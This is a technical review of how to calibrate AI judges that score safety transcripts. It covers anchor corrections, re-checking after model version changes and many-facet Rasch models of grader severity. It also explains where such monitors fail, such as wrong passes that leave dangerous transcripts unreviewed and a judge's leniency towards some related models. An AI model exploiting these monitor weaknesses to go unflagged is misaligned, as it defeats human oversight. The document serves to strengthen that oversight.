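|---|---|---|---|
| None | 191 points | 56% | 1% |
| Shift | 160 points | 10% | 16% |
| Line | 154 points | 10% | 16% |
| Matching the whole distribution | 178 points | 14% | 14% |

Ten anchors were enough for most of the gain. The shift reduced the typical error by 24 points with 10 anchors, 29 with 30 and 31 with 100. The difference between the shift and the line was too small to tell which was better. Matching the whole distribution did worse because it requires more estimates from the same number of anchors.

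Most of the error remained after the correction. Nova Lite still put 26 percent of the essays on the wrong side of the pass mark. Rescaling left the judges' correlations with human scores at 0.47 to 0.56, so they still disagreed with people about which essays were better. Some of the remaining error may also come from the human scores, since each Brazilian essay had only one. On a set of English essays scored by two trained raters, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed between 11 and 86 percent of all essays when measured against one rater, while the other rater wrongly failed 4 percent by the same measure.

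The correction sharply reduced Nova Lite's wrong failures but raised its wrong passes from 1 to 16 percent. In transcript grading, a wrong pass corresponds to a dangerous transcript that nobody reviews, so a team may prefer a shift that leaves some extra false alarms.

Rescaling doesn't remove halo either, the influence of a grader's overall impression on the scores for separate qualities. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that the AI judges showed more halo than trained people. Asking about each quality in a separate call roughly halved the halo among six cheaper judges. A judge that scores many Petri dimensions in one pass may have the same problem, so separate calls would be worth testing there.

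### Converting each category separately

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, let each of a judge's scores map to any human score. They write every score as a row of zeros with a single 1 in the position of its category. The judge's rows form a matrix Z and the human rows a matrix Y, and the method finds the matrix W that best converts one into the other:

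W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ ZᵀY

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant that keeps the calculation stable. The researchers set λ to one millionth, so in practice each row of W shows how often each human label occurred with one of the judge's scores, as a share of the total for that score. The method then replaces each score with the human label that occurred with it most often. A gave 3, 3 and 4 to the items that B scored 2, so B's 2s become 3s.

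Across 29 tasks and three models, with up to 100 labelled examples per task, agreement with people rose by an average of 142 percent. But a few extreme cases dominate that average. Two tasks, on which Claude 3 Sonnet's agreement rose from about 5 to 80 percent, account for nearly nine-tenths of that model's average gain. Its median gain was about 7 percent, and its agreement fell on four tasks.

In one of the extreme cases, the fluency of news summaries, all three models ended up within a point of 80 percent. This suggests the method was giving almost every summary the most common human label. The same could happen with transcripts. If people give 95 percent of them a 1, and most of the transcripts that a judge scores 4 are also harmless, the method can convert all the judge's scores to 1. The converted scores would then match the human scores 95 percent of the time, but no transcripts would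 be flagged. A team should check how many severe transcripts still score above the cutoff after any conversion of this kind.

Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, offer a compromise between a line and a free conversion of every category. Their method starts from the probability that a model gives to each possible score and corrects it with five numbers:

- an offset, which works like a shift
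- a gain, which works like a stretch
- a temperature, which softens probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1
- a concentration, which determines how tightly the true scores cluster around the corrected one
- a strength, which determines how far to trust the model over the general frequency of each score

The researchers tested CORDIAL on the star ratings of Amazon reviews and the sentiment of video transcripts, using four models. With 5 to 100 labelled examples, it beat eight other methods in 76 of 80 comparisons on log loss, which penalises a method for giving the correct answer a low probability. With the main model, CORDIAL did as well with 20 labels as the strongest competing method did with 28 to 54. But its most likely scores were no more accurate than that method's, so it mainly benefits teams that use the probabilities themselves.

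More flexible methods overtake it once there are enough labels. Wang and colleagues estimate the crossover with a short formula:

labels required = extra parameters / (2 × gap)

The gap is how much lower the flexible method's log loss would be than CORDIAL's with unlimited labels. On a five-point scale, the flexible method has 30 parameters, 25 more than CORDIAL. For music reviews the gap was 0.018, which gives a break-even point of about 700 labels, and the flexible method was clearly ahead at 1,000. Few teams will have that many trusted transcripts.

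CORDIAL also largely preserves the order of a judge's scores. With 20 labels, the flexible method noticeably reversed some neighbouring scores in 45 to 70 percent of fits, compared with at most 10 percent for CORDIAL. But CORDIAL works only with models whose probabilities are available, and neither study tested its method on safety transcripts.

### Re-scoring the anchors when a judge changes

A correction is valid only for the judge that scored the anchors. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays, and switching from the older model to the newer one shifted the average score in every pair.

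| Change of judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The direction of the change in severity between versions isn't predictable even within one model family, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much more severe. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two terms would have seen an apparent decline of 133 points in its students' writing. Correcting each version with 100 anchors reduced this false decline to nearly zero on average, and to within 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases.

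Comparing the same anchors before and after a change, which caught the four larger shifts with only 20 essays, is the most efficient check. Tracking weighted kappa on as many essays would have detected even the 133-point shift only 77 percent of the time, and kappa doesn't show whether the judge became more lenient or more severe. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the approximate number of anchors is:

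anchors = 8 × (standard deviation of the changes / smallest shift that matters)²

If a judge's scores for individual anchors change with a standard deviation of 0.7 points on a 1 to 5 scale, the team needs about 63 anchors to detect an average shift of 0.25 points.

A schedule for an AI judge could look like this:

| When | What to score | What to do with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the judge's first use | All anchors, about 100, with several in every category | Estimate the correction, and save the scores with the model version, prompt and settings |
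| Every week, or before each large batch | The same 20 anchors | If the average has moved by more than chance allows, score the full set before grading anything else |
| Before a new model version, prompt or rubric | All anchors, with both the old and new set-ups | Estimate a new correction, and never mix uncorrected scores from the two |
| When the material changes, such as longer transcripts or a new kind of misconduct | New anchors of that kind, which people score first | Check whether the old correction still fits |

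A weekly check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will raise two or three false alarms a year, so the team should follow a single alarm with a larger check before deciding on a new correction. The team should also look at the anchors in the top categories separately, because a judge's average may hardly move if it stops giving 5s but otherwise scores as before.

The old judge may no longer be available when the team wants to compare it with the new one. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study, after it had scored the Brazilian essays but before it could score the English ones, and discovered this when all 12 requests failed in a routine check on 12 fixed essays. If the team saved the old judge's anchor scores when it started using that judge, it can still measure the shift by scoring the same anchors with the replacement.

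## Statistical models of grader severity and category thresholds

Anchor-based correction adjusts one grader's scores at a time. A statistical model can estimate every grader's severity and every transcript's level together, using the transcripts that more than one grader scored to compare graders. The best-known such model is the many-facet Rasch model, which Linacre published in 1989. Exam boards use it when different people mark different candidates.

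### The many-facet Rasch model

The model predicts how likely a grader is to give one score rather than the score just below it:

log(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = item level − criterion difficulty − grader severity − threshold for k

- **Item level** is how concerning the transcript is.
- **Criterion difficulty** is how much it takes to score high on the quality in question. Sabotage would have a higher difficulty than exaggerating progress.
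- **Grader severity** has its essay-marking meaning here, so a higher value means lower scores. On a scale of concern, a high value belongs to a lenient grader.
- **Threshold** is how hard it is to move from score k − 1 to score k. All graders share the same thresholds in the basic model.

The unit is the logit. A difference of one logit multiplies the odds of the higher score by 2.72.

Suppose a transcript has a level of 1, the criterion difficulty is 0, and the four thresholds on a 1 to 5 scale are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Grader A has a severity of 0 and grader B has a severity of 1. For A, the log-odds of the four steps are 2.5, 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the odds are 12.2, 4.5, 1.6 and 0.6.

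To get probabilities, we start with 1 for the lowest score and multiply by the odds at each step. This gives 1, 12.2, 54.6, 90.0 and 54.6, which add up to 212.4. Dividing each number by the total gives A's column in this table, and the same steps give B's.

| Score | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 5.7% | 24.4% |
| 3 | 25.7% | 40.3% |
| 4 | 42.4% | 24.4% |
| 5 | 25.7% | 5.4% |
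| Average score | 3.87 | 3.00 |

Under a rule that flags every score of 4 or above, A would flag this transcript 68 percent of the time and B 30 percent.

Unlike the shift-and-stretch model, this one can't predict a score off the scale. The gap between graders A and B is 0.87 points here, but only 0.13 for a transcript with a level of 4, because both would nearly always give it a 5.

### Linking graders through shared items

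Suppose grader A scores only T1 to T5, and grader C scores only T6 to T10. If we raise both C's severity and the levels of C's transcripts by 1, every probability stays the same, because the formula contains only the difference between level and severity. So we can't tell from the scores whether C is lenient or C's transcripts are mild.

When two graders score some of the same transcripts, a difference in severity can be separated from a difference in the transcripts they were given. Suppose A and C use the scale in the same way and both also score T5 and T6. A's scores are then 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, and C's are 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5. Centring would raise all of A's scores by a point and lower all of C's by a point, so T5 would get a 4 from A and a 2 from C, although both had given it a 3. The Rasch model estimates the difference in severity from the transcripts that A and C share. Their scores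 on those transcripts are the same, so the estimated difference is zero and the gap between their averages is explained by the other transcripts.

Two graders can be compared on severity without scoring any of the same transcripts, as long as a chain of other graders connects them. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each scored four pieces of music. Each rater shared two pieces with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This design needs few ratings from each person, but errors build up along the chain. If every comparison between neighboring raters has the same margin of error, the margin for two raters on opposite sides of the ring is about five times as large.

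A safer design gives every pair of graders some transcripts in common. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes an algorithm that lists all the pairs and assigns items to each in turn. Five graders form ten pairs, so with 100 transcripts, each pair would share ten and each grader would score 40. According to the paper, estimates are generally less accurate when most grader–item combinations are unscored.

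Links between graders can also be missing without anyone noticing. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British medical exam. The examiners formed one connected network in the full data and in each set of three sittings that the researchers tried. But when the researchers used only the eighth and ninth sittings, the examiners split into 19 unconnected groups.

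The software in that study reports such splits. Other programs may not, particularly if they assume that all items come from a single normal distribution. Those programs can produce severity estimates even for graders who share no items, but the estimates depend on the graders' batches being alike, and centring fails when that same assumption is false.

AI judges make linking easy because they can all score every transcript, and their raw averages then show which of them are more severe. An AI judge that scores every transcript can also link human graders who have no transcripts in common, provided it doesn't misjudge one grader's batch more than another's.

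### What a single severity number misses

A grader who avoids the ends of the scale is too lenient on the worst transcripts and too harsh on the mildest. The two errors cancel across a balanced batch, so the basic model would estimate this grader's severity as about average.

Two extensions can describe such a grader. One gives each grader their own thresholds, and the other gives each grader their own slope, which multiplies everything on the right-hand side of the formula. In this table, all the graders have a severity of 0, but one has outer thresholds of −3 and 3 instead of −1.5 and 1.5, and another has a slope of 0.5 instead of 1.

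| Grader | Average score at level 3 | Chance of a 5 at level 3 | Chance of a 1 or a 5 at level 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.79 | 81% | 11% |
| Outer thresholds further out | 4.44 | 48% | 3% |
| Slope halved | 4.50 | 61% | 22% |

A grader with distant thresholds and a grader with a low slope give a severe transcript about the same average score. But on a middling transcript, the grader with distant thresholds hardly ever uses the ends of the scale, while the grader with a low slope uses them twice as often as an ordinary grader. A low slope therefore means that a grader's scores are noisy as well as compressed. Personal thresholds better describe a grader who saves the 5 for more severe transcripts.

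Both extensions have long been used in essay marking. *Linking essay-writing tests using many-facet models and neural automated essay scoring* describes the version with personal thresholds as a popular way to study how raters' criteria differ. *Empirical comparison of item response theory models with rater's parameters* describes another model whose personal thresholds can represent raters who use only part of the scale.

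### Richer models and their price in data

Other extensions let a grader's habits change over time. Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, estimates a separate severity for each period of grading. Earlier models also did this but treated the periods as unrelated. Uto links each period's severity to that of the period before, which reduces the data needed to estimate them.

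*Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) combines most of these extensions and adds two order effects. The first is that the item a grader has just scored can affect the next score. For example, a person who has just read about sabotage might find the next transcript mild by comparison. An AI judge that scores each transcript in a separate call can't have this problem. The second is that the slope can change over a session as graders warm up or tire.

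The table shows how many numbers each extension adds per grader, for a 1 to 5 scale and five criteria.

| Extension | Habit it describes | Extra numbers per grader |
|---|---|---|
| Personal thresholds | Avoiding the ends, uneven category widths | 3 |
| Personal slope | Noisy or compressed scoring | 1 |
| Severity for each criterion | Harsher on some qualities than on others | 4 |
| Severity for each period | Drift | 1 for each period after the first |
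| Effect of the previous item | Contrast with what came before | 1 |

On a 1 to 10 scale, personal thresholds add eight numbers instead of three.

Thresholds near the top of the scale are the hardest to estimate, because few transcripts reach them. If a grader scores 500 transcripts and gives 25 of them a 4 and 10 a 5, the margin of error for the threshold between 4 and 5 is at least 0.7 logits either way. If the grader never gives a 5, as B doesn't, the usual method can't produce a finite estimate, because raising the threshold always fits the scores slightly better.

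Bayesian versions avoid this problem by starting with an assumption about which thresholds are plausible. They can also use partial pooling, which pulls the estimate for a grader with few scores towards the average for similar graders. But partial pooling needs enough graders to show how much they typically vary. Mignemi and colleagues consider this variation difficult to estimate with a panel of around five, and recommend giving each grader a separate starting assumption instead.

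### A regression framework for automated graders

In *Skewed Score*, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute adapted this approach to AI judges. They use ordered logistic regression, which works much like the Rasch model but compares all the scores up to a given point with all those above it. The predictors can include the grader, the AI model under test, the item, and combinations of these. A single analysis can then estimate both how far a judge's scores differ from a person's and which of two AI models did better.

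Combinations of judge and tested model matter most when a judge's severity varies. Giving each combination its own term in the statistical model would reveal leniency like GPT-5's towards some OpenAI models.

The framework can also estimate how much disagreement comes from severity. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, subtract each grader's estimated shift, simulate new scores and recalculate Krippendorff's alpha. In their example, alpha is below zero before the adjustment and substantially higher afterward. This works like adding a point to B's scores, but it can handle many graders and gives a margin of error.

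The paper's examples all use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but not how real judges behave. All graders also share one set of thresholds, so the framework as presented can't describe a grader who avoids 5s. The paper suggests adding response length as a predictor to test whether judges favour long answers. A positive result might not mean the judges are biased, because longer answers may really be better.

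### Predicting what each grader would say

In *LLM-RUBRIC*, Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) use an AI judge to predict the scores that individual human graders would give. They tested the method on conversations between users and AI assistants about Microsoft's cloud software. The judge, GPT-3.5, answers nine questions about each conversation, including one that rates overall satisfaction from 1 to 4, and the researchers record the probability it gives each possible answer. A small neural network then converts these probabilities into a prediction for each grader. Its weights have a part that all graders share and a part specific to each grader.

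The training data came from 24 professional annotators, who each scored about 31 artificial conversations. The test used 223 real conversations, which 13 of the same annotators held and scored.

| Method of predicting overall satisfaction | Typical error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the average | 0.82 | |
| The AI judge's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| The same score, adjusted for each person | 0.78 | 0.21 |
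| All nine questions, no personal weights | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine questions, with personal weights | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Personal weights and the extra questions both helped a lot, but the last row is hard to believe. If both figures cover all the scores together, a correlation of 0.35 is incompatible with a typical error below about 0.75. They could be compatible if the correlations were calculated separately for each person, but then most of the variation in scores would have to come from differences between people's averages. So the order of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gains.

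A further test by Hashemi and colleagues helps separate scale use from differences in what people value. They gave the network each person's real answers to the eight detailed questions and asked it to predict that person's overall score. With no personal weights, the correlation was 0.58. Adding a rising curve for each person, which corrects only for scale use, raised it to 0.65, and full personal weights raised it to 0.72. About half of the gain came from scale use, and the rest presumably from differences in how people weigh qualities such as conciseness and good citations.

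The price was moderate. Performance levelled off at about 80 percent of the training data, or roughly 25 conversations per person.

Hashemi and colleagues stress that their network predicts the score each grader would give, not a true score, so someone still has to decide whose opinion counts. They suggest averaging the predictions for a set of trusted graders. Lawyers searching for relevant documents might prefer to use the highest prediction, so that they review any document that even one trusted grader would have picked. Using the highest prediction would also suit a team looking for dangerous transcripts.

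### Nine AI models on a hate speech scale

The most detailed Rasch analysis of AI graders covers social media comments written by people, not AI outputs. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the Measuring Hate Speech collection, in which 11,143 people answered ten questions about 50,070 comments. The questions range in severity from whether a comment is negative or disrespectful to whether it calls for mass killing. Nine AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered the same questions about up to 5,990 of the comments.

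All nine models called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. Their severities ranged from −0.18 for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama, a gap slightly larger than the one between A and B in the worked example. In a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments less readily (a correlation of 0.52).

Separate scales fitted to the AI models' answers and to people's answers put the comments in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.916). But the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide were higher on the AI models' scale, so a comment had to be more extreme for the models to agree with them than for people to. On one violent comment about disabled people, about 88 percent of each group saw a call for violence, but 75 percent of people and only 11 percent of AI models saw a call for mass killing. The models seem to have read the extreme questions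 more literally than people did.

A single severity score for each model hides this pattern. Every model was more likely to apply the general label "hate speech" than its overall severity would predict, and most were less likely to agree with the extreme questions.

The thresholds for the extreme questions were also out of order. Swapping the two middle thresholds in the worked example, to give −1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 1.5, shows the effect. A transcript with a level of 0 then has a 33 percent chance of getting a 2, the same chance of getting a 4, and only a 20 percent chance of getting a 3. In fact, 3 is never the most likely score for a transcript at any level.

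Ordinary agreement figures did not reveal this. For the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 among the AI models and 0.70 among people. Graders can agree well on a question like this if they all treat it as yes-or-no and use only the ends of the scale.

The usual remedy for disordered thresholds is to merge categories. The collection's creators had already reduced the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two categories for human raters, so the problem isn't unique to AI models. A team that finds disordered thresholds on a dimension such as sabotage could try merging categories too.

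### Which summaries are hard to grade

The second large study, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), does concern AI outputs, though not safety. The researchers analysed 1,600 of the news summaries in SummEval. They added scores from 17 open AI models with up to 14 billion parameters to the existing scores from three experts and five crowd workers. They then fitted one Rasch model to the people's scores and another to the AI models' scores.

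They then asked whether people and AI models found the same summaries hard to grade. For each quality of each summary, they measured how far the scores were from what the Rasch model predicted after allowing for graders' severity. A large average gap means graders scored the summary erratically on that quality.

| Graders compared | Rank correlation of quality | Rank correlation of grading difficulty |
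|---|---|---|
| All people, all AI models | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people, seven largest AI models | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts only, seven largest AI models | 0.69 | 0.09 |

The larger AI models agreed fairly well with experts about which summaries were good, but hardly at all about which were difficult. The AI models had the most trouble with factual consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people had the most trouble with coherence.

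Noise probably explains part of the low correlation. Each summary's quality is estimated from 32 scores from people, or 12 from experts, but the difficulty of grading it on one criterion is estimated from only eight scores from people, or three from experts. Cong and colleagues also forced the thresholds to be in order when they fitted their models, so they couldn't have found disordered ones. Still, based on these results, a team has little reason to assume that AI judges are unreliable on the same transcripts that people disagree about.

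### Is misfit a fault in the grader or in the model?

Researchers disagree about what to change when scores don't match a Rasch model's predictions. Sachdeva and Boudol take the traditional Rasch position that the data should fit the model, so they treat poor fit as information about the questions, the graders or the concept being measured rather than as a reason to adjust the model.

The argument for using the same slope for every grader is that it keeps comparisons independent of the grader. In the basic formula, severity cancels out when we compare two transcripts graded by the same person, so the difference between T7 and T9 is the same number of logits for everyone. With personal slopes, the same difference can count twice as much for one grader as for another, so "one unit worse" no longer means the same thing for everyone.

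Rasch analysts check each grader's infit, which compares how far the grader's scores fall from the model's predictions with how far ordinary noise would move them. The expected value is 1, and a much higher value means the grader is erratic. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests*, a study of tests for managers, advises retraining or replacing raters whose infit is more than two standard deviations from the average. All five of the study's raters passed, but the rule could not have flagged any of them, because in a group of five no value can be more than 1.8 standard deviations from the group's average. Cong and colleagues avoided this problem by using fixed limits of 0.5 and 1.5.

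Mignemi and colleagues, by contrast, consider it unrealistic to assume that all raters are equally consistent, so they model the differences. This keeps scores that a Rasch analyst might throw away, but a more flexible model can also fit noise. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether each added term improves predictions for scores not used to fit the model.

The choice between removing graders with poor fit and changing the model doesn't always matter. In Cong and colleagues' study, the correlation in grading difficulty fell from 0.09 to 0.07 when they removed those graders, and rose to 0.12 when they kept everyone and let severity vary by quality.

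If transcript scores do not fit the statistical model before the main grading begins, it makes sense to treat the misfit as a fault to repair, because the team can still rewrite a category, change a judge's prompt or drop the judge. Once expensive human scores are in, fitting a richer model is usually better than discarding them.

### When a difference in values looks like severity

Neither side's method can show whether an unusual grader is wrong. As with anchors, a correction can treat a difference in values as leniency. Suppose three in ten transcripts involve whistleblowing, and one grader scores those transcripts two logits lower than the other graders do but agrees with them about the rest. A model with one severity per grader would estimate a leniency of roughly 0.6 logits. Correcting for it would distort the grader's other scores and still leave most of the disagreement about whistleblowing.

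Adding a separate term for whistleblowing would let the model describe the grader's scores accurately, but it could make matters worse. If a team then subtracted that term as a bias, it would erase a defensible opinion only because most graders disagreed with it. A personal slope can have a similar effect, because the model gives less weight to a grader who ranks outputs differently from everyone else.

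Several checks can help to tell the two apart:

- **Estimate severity separately for each kind of transcript.** A difference in scale use should appear everywhere, while a difference in values should be concentrated in certain subjects. Sachdeva and Boudol did this by the group that a comment targeted, and 82 of 126 combinations of AI model and group departed significantly from the model's general severity. All nine models were quicker to see hatred in comments about Muslims, for example.
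- **Change something that shouldn't matter.** When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine AI models became significantly slower to flag comments. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of moving up a category fell by almost half. A considered opinion wouldn't depend on the order of the questions.
- **Read the transcripts with the largest unexplained gaps, and ask the graders for their reasons.** This is how Sachdeva and Boudol noticed that AI models were reading the extreme questions literally. That is a difference in interpretation, and a clearer question might remove it.
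- **Report the results with and without the correction.** If a conclusion about an AI model changes, readers should know that it depends on treating some graders' views as errors.

The first check fails if a grader's values affect every transcript equally. Someone who thinks AI models should never act without permission may score every transcript in a batch of autonomous tasks a point higher, and their scores would show the same pattern as severity. An analyst could tell the two apart only from the grader's reasons or from their scores on a different kind of batch.
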